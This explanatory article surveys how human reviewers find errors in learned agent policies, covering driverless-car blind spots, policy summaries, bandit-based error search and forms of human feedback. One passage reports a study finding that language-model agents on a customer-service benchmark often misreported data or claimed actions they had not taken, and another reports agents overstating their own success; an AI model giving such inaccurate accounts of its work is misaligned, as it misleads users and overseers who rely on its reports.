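# Human feedback for finding errors in learned agent policies

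## What counts as an error in a learned policy, and why people are needed to find it

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. In a learned policy, a training procedure has fitted that rule to data, or to a reward that scores how well the agent did. Game-playing programs, robots, driverless cars and language-model agents (language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools) use learned policies. Such a policy can do well on average and still act badly every time in one particular kind of situation. No line of code spells out what the agent will do there, so developers mostly have to find the mistake in the agent's behaviour. Much of that work falls to reviewers, who watch or read what an agent did and judge whether it was acceptable.

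### A car that has never met an ambulance

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive in a simulator with turns, stops and traffic, but no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car confidently keeps driving when it meets an ambulance, though it should pull over. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (Matheson, 2019) gives a version of this example in which the car lacks the sensors to tell an ambulance with flashing lights from a large white car.

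The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a training algorithm strengthens those that lead to more reward. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the road, and the vehicles around it. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as braking or pulling over. The *reward* is a number for each step, perhaps a small plus for progress and a large minus for a collision. A *trajectory* records, in order, the states the agent met and the actions it took during one run. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also separates the state from the agent's observation of it. The ambulance is part of the state, but the car's observation contains only a large white vehicle.

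One more term is the *action value*, or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Some invented values for the example:

| What is really there | Q of driving on | Q of pulling over |
|---|---|---|
| Large white car | 10 | 7 |
| Ambulance | −40 | 6 |

Suppose that one in a thousand of these large white vehicles is an ambulance. The car cannot tell the two apart, so its policy must choose the same action for both. Driving on is worth 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−40) = 9.95 on average, and pulling over is worth about 7, so the policy with the higher average reward is to drive on. More training would not change that, even on real roads and with a reward that punishes blocking an ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that cannot distinguish two such states in a simulator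 cannot learn to act optimally in them, however much simulated experience it gets.

The same numbers separate an error from an action that is merely second best. Pulling over for an ordinary white car loses 3 points, and a passenger might find it odd but hardly unacceptable. Driving on past an ambulance loses 46. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a program, called an "oracle", that accepted the agent's action if the gap Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) stayed below a cutoff, where a* is the best action available. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only actions with a large gap. Human reviewers have no table of action values, but they face the same choice of cutoff, and two reviewers who set it differently will count different numbers of errors in the same trajectory.

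### Failed runs, errors and faults

People often use one word for three things that can go wrong with an agent. A *failed run* is a trajectory that ends without reaching its goal. An *error* is a single action that is unacceptable in the situation where the agent took it. A *fault* is the flaw inside the agent that produces errors. In the running example, the failed run is a trip that ends in a collision with the ambulance, the error is driving on when the car should have pulled over, and the fault is the missing input.

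The distinction between the last two comes from software engineering. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) apply it to an agent that plays a strategy game. They call a single inadequate decision a "failure", a term whose meaning varies between papers. Their agent chose its moves by predicting future states of the game, and one of its faults was predicting that the health of a player's base would rise over time, which the rules make impossible. A bad purchase resulting from this prediction would be an error. Khanna and colleagues count a decision as bad even if the agent later plays well enough to make up for it.

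That last rule matters because a run can fail without any error by the policy. For example, a car can do everything right and still end up in a crash when another driver runs a red light. A run can also end well despite a serious error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, describes an example in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that had its stop arms out and was picking up children. This is illegal in Texas, but it did not lead to a crash.

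Successes of this sort may be common among language-model agents. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, which tests agents on customer requests for an airline and a shop. They checked whether each agent had followed the company's rules, described those rules correctly, reported data accurately and done what it told the customer it had done, as well as how well it had served the customer. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes contained a violation. These checks were judged by GPT-5, itself a language model, so the exact range deserves some caution, though Cao and colleagues also reviewed 131 cases by hand.

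One error can have several possible causes. A self-driving car may fail to pull over for an ambulance because nothing in its input identifies the ambulance, or because it detects the ambulance but misjudges the room at the roadside. The two failures look identical on video, but a new sensor would fix only the first.

### Why the usual signals miss it

Average scores miss a systematic error when the situation is rare, and they miss it completely when they don't measure what goes wrong. Driverless cars currently show both effects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024, over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo (2026) reports 82% fewer injury crashes, over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. Despite these very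 good averages, the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless cars in July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. NHTSA addressed the whole industry and named no company, but in November *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reported that a Waymo in San Francisco had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic.

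A car that blocks an ambulance has not crashed, so the crash rate could stay very low despite these errors. They look similar to the error in the simulator example, but the underlying faults may well be different.

Reward fails for a related reason, since it can only penalise what its designers thought to include. If a simulator has no ambulances, the agent cannot be penalised for blocking one. Even a corrected reward may not help an agent that cannot tell the situations apart, as the arithmetic above showed.

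A car cannot reveal its blind spots by flagging the moments when it is unsure and sending them to a person. A blind spot is a region of situations in which the policy errs systematically without detecting the error. Large white vehicles, for example, are common on the road, and the car has passed thousands of them in training with good results, so its confidence is high even when it errs.

Language-model agents can state their confidence in words, but so far this has not worked much better. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 hard software tasks, then had the same models inspect the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, against a true success rate of 22%. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 73% against 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 61% against 27%.

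Overconfidence alone could easily be corrected by lowering every estimate, but the estimates also ranked runs poorly, which is a bigger problem for anyone planning a review. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the three models gave the successful run the higher estimate between 51% and 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A reviewer who started with the least confident runs would therefore have done little better than one who chose runs at random. Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating raised the figure for two of them, to 57% and 64%, but with only 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same overconfidence for GPT-5.1 on all five of its benchmarks, with each of three ways of eliciting confidence. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the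 estimates concern whole tasks rather than single actions, but low confidence still looks like a weak guide to where the errors are.

### What a person adds

The most obvious thing people contribute is information. A person in the driver's seat sees the flashing lights and hears the siren. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies a similar problem in office work, where agents break an organisation's rules because they lack the facts that decide whether a rule applies. For example, a rule might forbid sending certain files to outsiders, while nothing in the agent's input shows that the recipient is an outsider. Human reviewers labelled 286 of 300 runs on risky tasks as violations. When the experimenters added the general rules to the agents' instructions but still withheld the particular facts, the paper counted 122 violations in 300.

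People also bring common sense about situations that no designer listed, and a standard for judging the agent's decisions. Khanna and colleagues argue that many of the domains where people would use such agents have no objective ground truth to check a decision against. Several responses may be fine, and only someone who knows the particular aeroplane or patient can say whether the agent's response was good enough. Khanna and colleagues therefore define an inadequate decision by the standards of the user who judges it. This definition reflects how such reviews work, but it makes "unacceptable" a judgement with which another competent reviewer may disagree.

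Reviewers can also be wrong. Before the Waymo in Austin passed the school bus, it stopped, and its software sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The request for help came at the right moment, and the human answer produced the error. Wrong answers like this, and blame assigned to the wrong step, are a large subject of their own.

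### Locating errors and improving the policy

Most research on human feedback uses it to train policies rather than to find errors in them. In *interactive learning*, a person watches an agent as it trains and steers it, for example by signalling approval or disapproval. In *active learning*, the learning program chooses which cases to ask a person about. In *preference-based learning*, people say which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and a training algorithm fits the policy to those choices, usually through an estimated reward. Metz and colleagues note that this last form has become so common that many people treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as a synonym for it.

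All three mostly use the person's answers to improve the policy. Ramakrishnan and colleagues first use them to map where the policy is wrong, and the ambulance example shows why. Suppose a person takes the wheel and pulls over, and the developers feed this correction straight back into training. The car still cannot tell ambulances from white cars, so either the correction is outweighed by thousands of uneventful encounters, or the car learns it and starts pulling over for every large white car on the motorway. With a map of blind spots, the car can instead ask a human what to do when it is near a large white vehicle. Engineers can also use the map to find which distinction the car's input lacks.

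The two aims overlap. A yes-or-no label on an action can serve either one, and choosing which cases to show a person is an active-learning problem however the answers are used.

### Counting what a review finds

Recall and precision measure how well a review did. *Recall* is the share of the real errors that the reviewer reported, and *precision* is the share of the reports that were real errors. If a trajectory contains 200 actions, 10 of which are errors, and the reviewer reports 8 actions, 6 of which are errors, then recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. It is easy to raise either number if the other is allowed to fall. For example, a reviewer who reports all 200 actions has a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%.

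Precision is easier to measure than recall, because somebody can recheck the 8 reports, while recall requires knowing about the 4 errors that nobody reported. Khanna and colleagues, who applied both measures to faults, avoided this problem by choosing the faults in advance. They searched their agent for predictions that were objectively wrong, checked these by hand, exaggerated those too faint to notice, and gave every participant the same ten to find. Reviewers of an agent in ordinary use have no such list, so a claim to have found "most" of the errors needs other support.

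### The order of the work

A full review has six stages: choose, ask, review, combine, test, repair. Nobody can watch millions of miles of driving, so someone first chooses which behaviour to look at. In Austin, a news event prompted this choice. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the school district found 20 illegal passes since August 2025 when it checked footage from its buses after a similar incident in Atlanta. Someone then decides whether to ask reviewers for a yes-or-no judgement on each action, a better action, or a comparison. Reviewers can work from recordings or watch live, ready to take control. They will contradict one another, and one reviewer will give different answers for situations that look the same to the agent, so someone has to combine the answers. A test then checks whether the marked error caused the bad outcome, for instance by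 rerunning the agent from that point with a different action.

Repair is the last step, and reviewers have to look again after it. On November 5, 2025, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. In a later letter, which NHTSA has published, the district listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. On December 10, Waymo notified NHTSA of a safety recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The pass that NTSB describes, with the mistaken answer from Michigan, happened a month later.

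## Choosing which behaviour to show the reviewer

A fleet of driverless cars produces far more behaviour than anyone can watch, so every review starts by selecting a sample. The simplest way is to draw runs at random. More sophisticated methods have to beat random sampling, so we need to work out how many errors it can find.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a policy makes a certain error in a share p of its runs. One randomly drawn run is free of the error with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the error at least once is therefore:

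1 − (1 − p)^n

If an error occurs in one run in a hundred, a reviewer who watches 100 runs has a 63% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires about 300 runs, because 0.99^n falls to 0.05 when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298. For any small error rate p, a 95% chance requires about 3/p runs, so an error that occurs in one run in a thousand requires about 3,000.

A sample with no errors is weak evidence that a policy has no rare errors. If a reviewer watches 300 random runs and sees no error, the error rate is probably below 1%. But an error that occurs in one run in a thousand would be absent from 74% of samples that size.

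The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises the error whenever it appears. A reviewer with a recall of 60% would notice an error that occurs in 1% of runs in only 0.6% of them, and so needs about 500 runs. The runs must be independent and come from the conditions in which the agent will work. Three hundred moments from one car trip share the same road, weather and traffic, so a reviewer learns much less from them than from 300 trips. A reviewer also can't learn how the car responds to an ambulance from simulated trips without ambulances, however many there are.

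In the running example, one large white vehicle in a thousand was an ambulance. A reviewer who watched randomly chosen clips of large white vehicles would need about 3,000 clips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one ambulance. If the developers could identify the ambulances using another record, such as audio of sirens, a few clips would be enough.

### Selecting by importance

Much of the research on targeted selection concerns *policy summaries*, which are short sets of clips meant to show how an agent behaves. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that has become a standard benchmark. Its premise is that a moment matters if the choice of action there makes a big difference. With Q(s, a) as the action value, the importance of a state s is:

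I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions available in s.

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and computes the importance I(s) at every step. The summary holds a fixed number of clips. Once it is full, a new moment replaces the least important clip only if its importance is higher. Each clip includes some steps before and after the important moment, and a minimum gap between clips prevents overlap. In their experiments, Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps, taken from 50 simulated games.

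The five most important moments may be nearly identical, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary and replaces that clip if the new moment is more important. A less important moment of a different kind can then stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested both versions with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for choosing the better player. In an experiment with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the agent's play. The clips from the start were misleading, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds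 were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the diverse version as with random clips.

These effects are substantial, but picking the better of two agents is a different task from finding one agent's errors. The table below applies the formula to two scenes from the driving example, again with invented values.

| Scene | The car's own Q-values | Importance from the car's values | Importance from the true values |
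|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | brake 6, drive on −60 | 66 | 66 |
| Ambulance approaches | drive on 10, pull over 7 | 3 | 46 |

A summary with room for one clip will show the pedestrian, for whom the car brakes correctly, so the reviewer will see only careful driving. The ambulance, where the wrong choice actually loses 46 points, gets the same low score as any large white car and ranks among thousands of uneventful scenes.

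Amir and Amir acknowledge that a low-quality agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the values of several agents. They also point out that the formula depends on the worst available action, even if no agent would take it. On a two-way road, for example, a car can nearly always swerve into oncoming traffic, so almost every moment looks important. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) instead used the gap between the best and second-best actions for its Pac-Man agents. This avoids the problem with swerving but doesn't solve the one in the ambulance example.

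In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use a similar concept, *critical states*, which they define as states in which it is very important to take a certain action. They too identify these states from the policy itself. They showed participants the critical states of two policies for the video game Pong, one trained for much longer than the other. This helped participants trust each policy to a degree that suited its performance.

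Gaps in such a collection may also be informative, but only if the reviewer notices them. If a car's hundred most critical moments include pedestrians, red lights and sharp bends but no emergency vehicles, the reviewer has good reason to look for moments that include one.

### Disagreements, rare moments and searches

Another option is to look for states where two policies choose different actions. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) run one agent and check at every step what the other would have done. When the two differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps. The simulation then returns to the point of disagreement and the original agent continues, which gives two clips with the same starting point.

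The algorithm ranks these pairs by the difference in value between the two end states, using the sum of both agents' rescaled estimates. This filters out disagreements that make no real difference to the outcome, such as whether to overtake on the left or the right. The agents then swap roles, because the agent in control determines which situations come up.

In a study with 74 participants, people who saw disagreements were significantly better at identifying the stronger of two agents than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. This held for all three pairs of agents, which played Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. Amitai and Amir partly attribute the weaker results with HIGHLIGHTS to a single clip, in which the best agent hopped between logs in a way that looked indecisive. One odd clip can strongly affect people's judgement when they see only five.

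A second study, with 45 participants, had less clear results. Participants judged which of two driving agents showed a trait more strongly, and they did significantly better with clips of disagreements than with HIGHLIGHTS clips in only one comparison. That difference was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

A team looking for errors would naturally compare the old and new versions of a policy, since an update may break something that used to work. But looking at where two policies disagree cannot expose an error they share. For example, two cars trained in the same simulator without ambulances will both keep driving when they meet one. Comparing policies has also received little attention. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found 29 works on policy summaries up to 2024, only two of which compared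 policies.

Clips can also show unusually rare or common situations. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, selected moments by how often the agent had met the state and by how evenly it had spread its choices over the available actions, which they treated as a sign of uncertainty. They also selected states whose estimated value was lower, or higher, than that of every possible next state.

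One study tested 11 kinds of summary of agent behaviour with 82 participants, 77 of whom were kept in the analysis. The three agents played Frogger: one was well tuned, one reacted to cars from too far away, and one had been punished so heavily for drowning during training that it never got across the river. Participants judged where each agent spent its time and where it needed practice.

No single criterion gave an accurate picture of all three agents. Clips of only bad moments made the well-tuned agent look worse than it was, while a mixture of frequent and infrequent situations did fairly well. Including one clip of every kind led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence. Participants also misidentified the problem with the agent that avoided the river. They thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs.

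Rarity looks promising for finding blind spots because it does not depend on the agent's Q-values. But if the program counts the agent's observations, it will group ambulances with other large white vehicles, and they will not appear rare. To find the ambulances, the count has to include information that the agent lacks, such as siren audio or emergency dispatch records. Rarity can also be used to trigger a request for human help during a run.

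Reviewers can also search for clips themselves, for example by requesting every approach to a stopped school bus. ASQ-IT is an interface for such queries. The Austin school district did much the same by hand when it reviewed footage from its buses. Searching uses people's knowledge of how things go wrong, which is not in any of the agent's own numbers, but it only finds errors that somebody thought to look for.

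### Active learning and confident errors

Active learning has a similar budget problem because a developer can usually pay people to label only a few of many cases. The usual rule, *uncertainty sampling*, is to ask about the cases in which the model is least confident, retrain it on the answers, and repeat. Suppose a classifier labels three photos as cats, with confidences of 0.52, 0.70 and 0.97. If the developer can pay for only one label, they ask about the photo at 0.52.

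This makes sense for training. The model is almost evenly split on the 0.52 photo, so labelling it adds information, while a label on the 0.97 photo will usually just confirm the prediction. Another rule, *query by committee*, selects cases on which several models disagree, much like the disagreement clips above.

Uncertainty sampling, however, is poorly suited to finding blind spots, because it favours cases where the model has low confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, distinguish "known unknowns", which are errors made with low confidence, from "unknown unknowns", which are errors made with high confidence. In their example, every dog in the training photos is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour separates the two perfectly, so a classifier may learn to use colour alone and confidently label a white dog as a cat,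 an error that uncertainty sampling would leave until last.

Lakkaraju and colleagues instead searched among a classifier's confident predictions. They took every case the classifier had assigned to one chosen class with confidence above 0.65, and grouped the cases by similarity in features and confidence. If the classifier misclassifies one white dog, for example, it probably misclassifies the other white dogs in that group too.

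They then used a *bandit* algorithm to decide which group to sample next. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to find out which machines pay best while spending as little as possible on the bad ones. Here each group is a machine, and a play means getting the true label for one random case from the group. The payoff is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for each label.

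The algorithm tries every group once. After that, it picks the group with the highest sum of its average payoff so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with fewer labels. In a standard version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of labels so far and n is the number from that group.

Suppose 10 labels from group A have revealed 6 errors, and 2 labels from group B have revealed none. Ignoring the cost of labels, A scores 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next label goes to B, even though A has had a much higher error rate. If that label reveals no error, B drops to 1.31 and A rises to 1.32, so the search returns to A. Each case leaves its group once it has a label, so Lakkaraju and colleagues also gave older results less weight as a group shrank.

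They tested this on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and photos of cats and dogs. The search could request labels for up to 20% of its cases. On the photos, the bandit requested few labels for white cats, which the classifier had seen in training, and many for white chihuahuas and brown dogs. The full method came closer to the best possible total reward than random sampling, uncertainty sampling and two methods that looked for outliers.

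There are two reasons for caution before applying this method to policies. First, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the errors in three of the four datasets by removing whole subgroups from the training data, which favours a method that searches for clusters. Second, the method assumes that the available features distinguish errors from correct cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that without such features, no algorithm would do better than blind search. In the ambulance example, the car's own input lacks such a feature, so the grouping would have to use other records.

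Low confidence can still be worth checking, since agents also make errors when they are unsure. It just should not decide the whole sample.

### Do summaries help people find errors?

Most of the studies so far asked participants to compare agents. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) came closer to error-finding. They built a driving agent with a deliberate flaw. It drove well in three lanes of a motorway, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy built around a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. Participants watched a summary of five runs, then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over from the agent.

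Menkes and colleagues scored each candidate summary by training a small model on its runs and measuring how well that model predicted the agent's actions elsewhere. Among 160 participants, those who saw a high-scoring summary were better at spotting the scenes that needed a takeover than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

This is encouraging, but the comparison was with a deliberately poor summary, so the result does not show that the method beats random clips. The flaw also covered a quarter of the road, and a summary that predicts an agent's actions very well on average can still leave out a situation that comes up once in a thousand trips. In an earlier pilot, Menkes and colleagues found that collisions dominated people's impressions. Participants who saw a summary with crashes tended to match it to other scenes with crashes, whatever the speeds and lane changes.

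Reviewers can also be shown a text summary of the agent's behaviour. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, write one from descriptions of 50 runs. Of the 192 participants in the analysis, 75.5% preferred the text to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, text and video did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. Six experts mostly agreed with the summaries, although one summary contained a claim about checking for walls that none of the experts who reviewed it accepted. Newer models would probably write better summaries, but they would still depend on the descriptions, so if a description called an ambulance a white vehicle, the summary would too.

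Showing more about each moment can also help. Septon and colleagues displayed the rewards an agent expected from each action, split into parts such as speed and lane changes. In two studies, this did more than HIGHLIGHTS to help participants work out the agents' priorities. A reviewer could use these rewards to see why a car drove on, but displaying them cannot show a scene that the selection left out.

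Reviewers' confidence is not a good check on whether the behaviour they saw was well chosen. In Amir and Amir's Pac-Man experiments, participants' confidence did not always match their accuracy. The researchers suspect that people who see a short summary think it is sufficient because they cannot tell what is missing.

### Dividing the budget

A sensible review combines random and targeted samples. Suppose a team has time to review 500 trips. It could choose 300 at random, which gives a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs in one trip in a hundred, provided the reviewers recognise it. The other 200 could cover situations that outside records show are rare, cases reviewers find through their own searches, disagreements between the old and new versions, and a few moments of high importance. The split is a matter of judgement. As results come in, the team can shift the remaining targeted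 reviews towards the groups where errors are turning up, as the bandit algorithm does.

Only the random trips can be used to estimate the policy's error rate. Suppose the reviewers find errors in 3 of the 300 random trips and 40 of the 200 targeted ones. The best estimate of the policy's error rate is 3/300, or 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. The 20% rate among the targeted trips mostly reflects how well the team chose them. Pooling all the trips gives 43/500, or 8.6%, but that figure would rise if the team got better at finding errors, even if the policy stayed the same. Similarly, the 20 illegal passes that the Austin school district found prove that there was a problem, but calculating a rate would require knowing how often Waymo's cars had met a stopped school bus.

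A team can estimate the error rate in a rare situation by randomly sampling cases of that situation. If the car errs in half of a random sample of ambulance encounters, and one trip in a thousand includes such an encounter, this error affects about 0.05% of all trips. A random sample of 300 trips would probably have included no examples of it.

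## Choosing what to ask the reviewer for

Once a team has picked its clips, it has to decide what to ask reviewers to do with them. Suppose the car makes ten decisions in a clip and, at the seventh, drives on past an ambulance. A reviewer could mark the seventh decision as unacceptable, press a "bad" button as the clip plays, say that the car should have pulled over, drive the same stretch themselves, pick another clip as better, or write a comment. All of these express disapproval, but some locate the error much more precisely than others.

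| Form of feedback | Effort | How precisely it locates the error | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability label | Low per action, high for a long run | One action | Errors missed under time pressure; reviewers with different cutoffs |
| Good-or-bad signal | Low | A few seconds of behaviour | Reaction delay; standards that shift as the agent improves |
| Correction | Moderate, as the reviewer must know a better action | One action, with an alternative | Changes that reflect taste |
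| Demonstration | A whole run of skilled control | Only by inference from differences | Slips and differences in style |
| Preference comparison | A few seconds for short clips | A whole clip | Careless answers; too much weight on how a clip ends |
| Written criticism | Varies with the detail requested | Anything from one action to the whole run | Vague wording; guesses about causes |

### Labels, corrections, demonstrations and comments

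An acceptability label is a yes-or-no judgement on one action, so it locates an error as precisely as a reviewer can. But a run of 200 actions needs 200 labels, and people who label live miss many errors. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), online workers watched an agent move through a maze and pressed one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one. They flagged 41.5% of the wrong moves when moves were 1.5 seconds apart, and 14.1% when they were half a second apart. Excluding workers who had labelled fewer than half of the moves only raised these figures to 53.4% and 21.6%. Using a recording that pauses at every action avoids the time pressure but makes the review longer.

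A correction adds what the agent should have done. On its own, it doesn't show that the original action was an error, because a reviewer may just prefer to brake a little earlier. It is safer to ask for an acceptability label first, and for a correction only if the answer is "unacceptable". A person who takes over the controls during a run also gives a correction, but under much more time pressure.

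*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses each form of feedback as a constraint on a reward function. If a reviewer corrects a trajectory, the corrected version must have at least as high a reward as the original. If a person demonstrates the task, the demonstration must have at least as high a reward as every other trajectory. A correction is therefore a comparison between two trajectories that are identical up to the corrected action, which is why it locates an error so well.

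Demonstrations are a poor way to find an agent's errors. If the person changes lane at the third decision and the agent doesn't, the two cars are in different situations by the seventh, so nobody can directly compare their actions there. A careful driver may also never get into the situations where the agent errs. Some tasks are too hard for most people to demonstrate. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, although many more people can judge whether it is flying well. Demonstrations and corrections also contain different amounts of noise, which matters when a team combines them.

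*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) divided ways of teaching an agent into showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating, and tested them with users in two kinds of task. Users found evaluating the most mentally demanding and the least usable. They found showing and categorising the easiest, even though showing looks like the most work. A demonstration is a form of showing, and an acceptability label is close to categorising, so the result is mildly encouraging for anyone who needs a lot of labels.

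Written criticism is the most flexible form of feedback. "It ignored the siren at the junction" gives a place, an error and a possible fault, while "too aggressive" gives none. Metz and colleagues point out that a program can interpret the same words in different ways. Reviewers often know that something went wrong without knowing why, as Knox and Stone observe about people who give agents advice, so a comment about the cause is best treated as a hypothesis to test. To make comments usable, a team can ask reviewers when the action happened, what was wrong with it, and what they saw that made it wrong.

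### Preference comparisons

Preference comparisons are the best-studied form of feedback, largely because people can make them quickly and fairly consistently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, rated them equally good, or said they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which nobody could have demonstrated by hand, from 900 answers gathered in under an hour.

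Christiano and colleagues turned these answers into rewards with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. If R(A) is the sum of the rewards of all steps in clip A, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 points for A gives 95%. A training algorithm adjusts the reward of each kind of step until these probabilities fit the answers. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even an obvious choice sometimes gets a careless answer. This assumption lowers the 95% to 91%.

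The formula contains only the sums, and this is a serious limitation for finding errors. Suppose that in clip A the car signals, pulls over for an ambulance and waits, and that each of these steps has a reward of 0. Clip B is worse, and two different sets of rewards explain why:

| What the car does in clip B | Rewards, version 1 | Rewards, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lane without signalling | 0 | −3 |
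| Drives on past the ambulance | −3 | 0 |
| Continues down the road | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −3 | −3 |

Both versions predict that 95% of reviewers will prefer clip A. In version 1 the car's mistake is passing the ambulance, and in version 2 it is the lane change. Showing the same pair to a thousand more people would give a more accurate estimate of the percentage, but it wouldn't help decide between the versions.

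*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) treats this ambiguity as the main problem. Most methods fit rewards or similar values to whole clips, then use them one step at a time, even though the data barely constrain the values for individual steps. *PAWS* instead trains the policy on the total for each clip, and this worked better than existing methods on simulated robot tasks. It is a good solution for training, but it doesn't identify which step was wrong, so it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know.

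More comparisons help if they contain new combinations of steps. Suppose that in clip C the car changes lane without signalling but then pulls over for the ambulance. Version 1 predicts an even split between A and C, while version 2 predicts that 95% of people will prefer A. Twenty answers would usually be enough to tell which version is closer to the truth. But if the car changes lane before every ambulance it passes, no clip like C exists, and the answers will support both versions equally.

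Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, a version of query by committee. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Some training methods break the tie by favouring certain kinds of reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for rewards that are large or that change sharply from one step to the next. In the example above, rewards of 0, −3 and 0 have a penalty of 12 before weighting, while −1, −1 and −1 have a penalty of 1. Both sets sum to −3, so the penalty favours spreading that total evenly over the three steps. Smooth rewards can make training more stable, but the smoothing hides an error in a single action.

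Nayak and colleagues also asked for the reason behind each of 350 choices, using tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A tag of "gave way to emergency vehicle" would favour version 1 in the driving example. The tags apply to the whole clip, so they narrow down what was better about it but don't show when the better behaviour occurred. Another way to get information about individual steps is to add a few expert demonstrations to a large set of comparisons, as in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

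When a clip is shorter, fewer steps could explain the reviewer's judgment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used comparisons of whole trajectories and suggests that some of the noise in its results came from the difficulty of telling which steps mattered. But very short clips lack context. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a short clip. A longer clip was more useful than a shorter one, though less useful per frame, so the team chose the shortest length at which viewing time, rather than this initial confusion, determined how long an answer took. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, similarly found through both theory and experiments that clips can be too short as well as too long.

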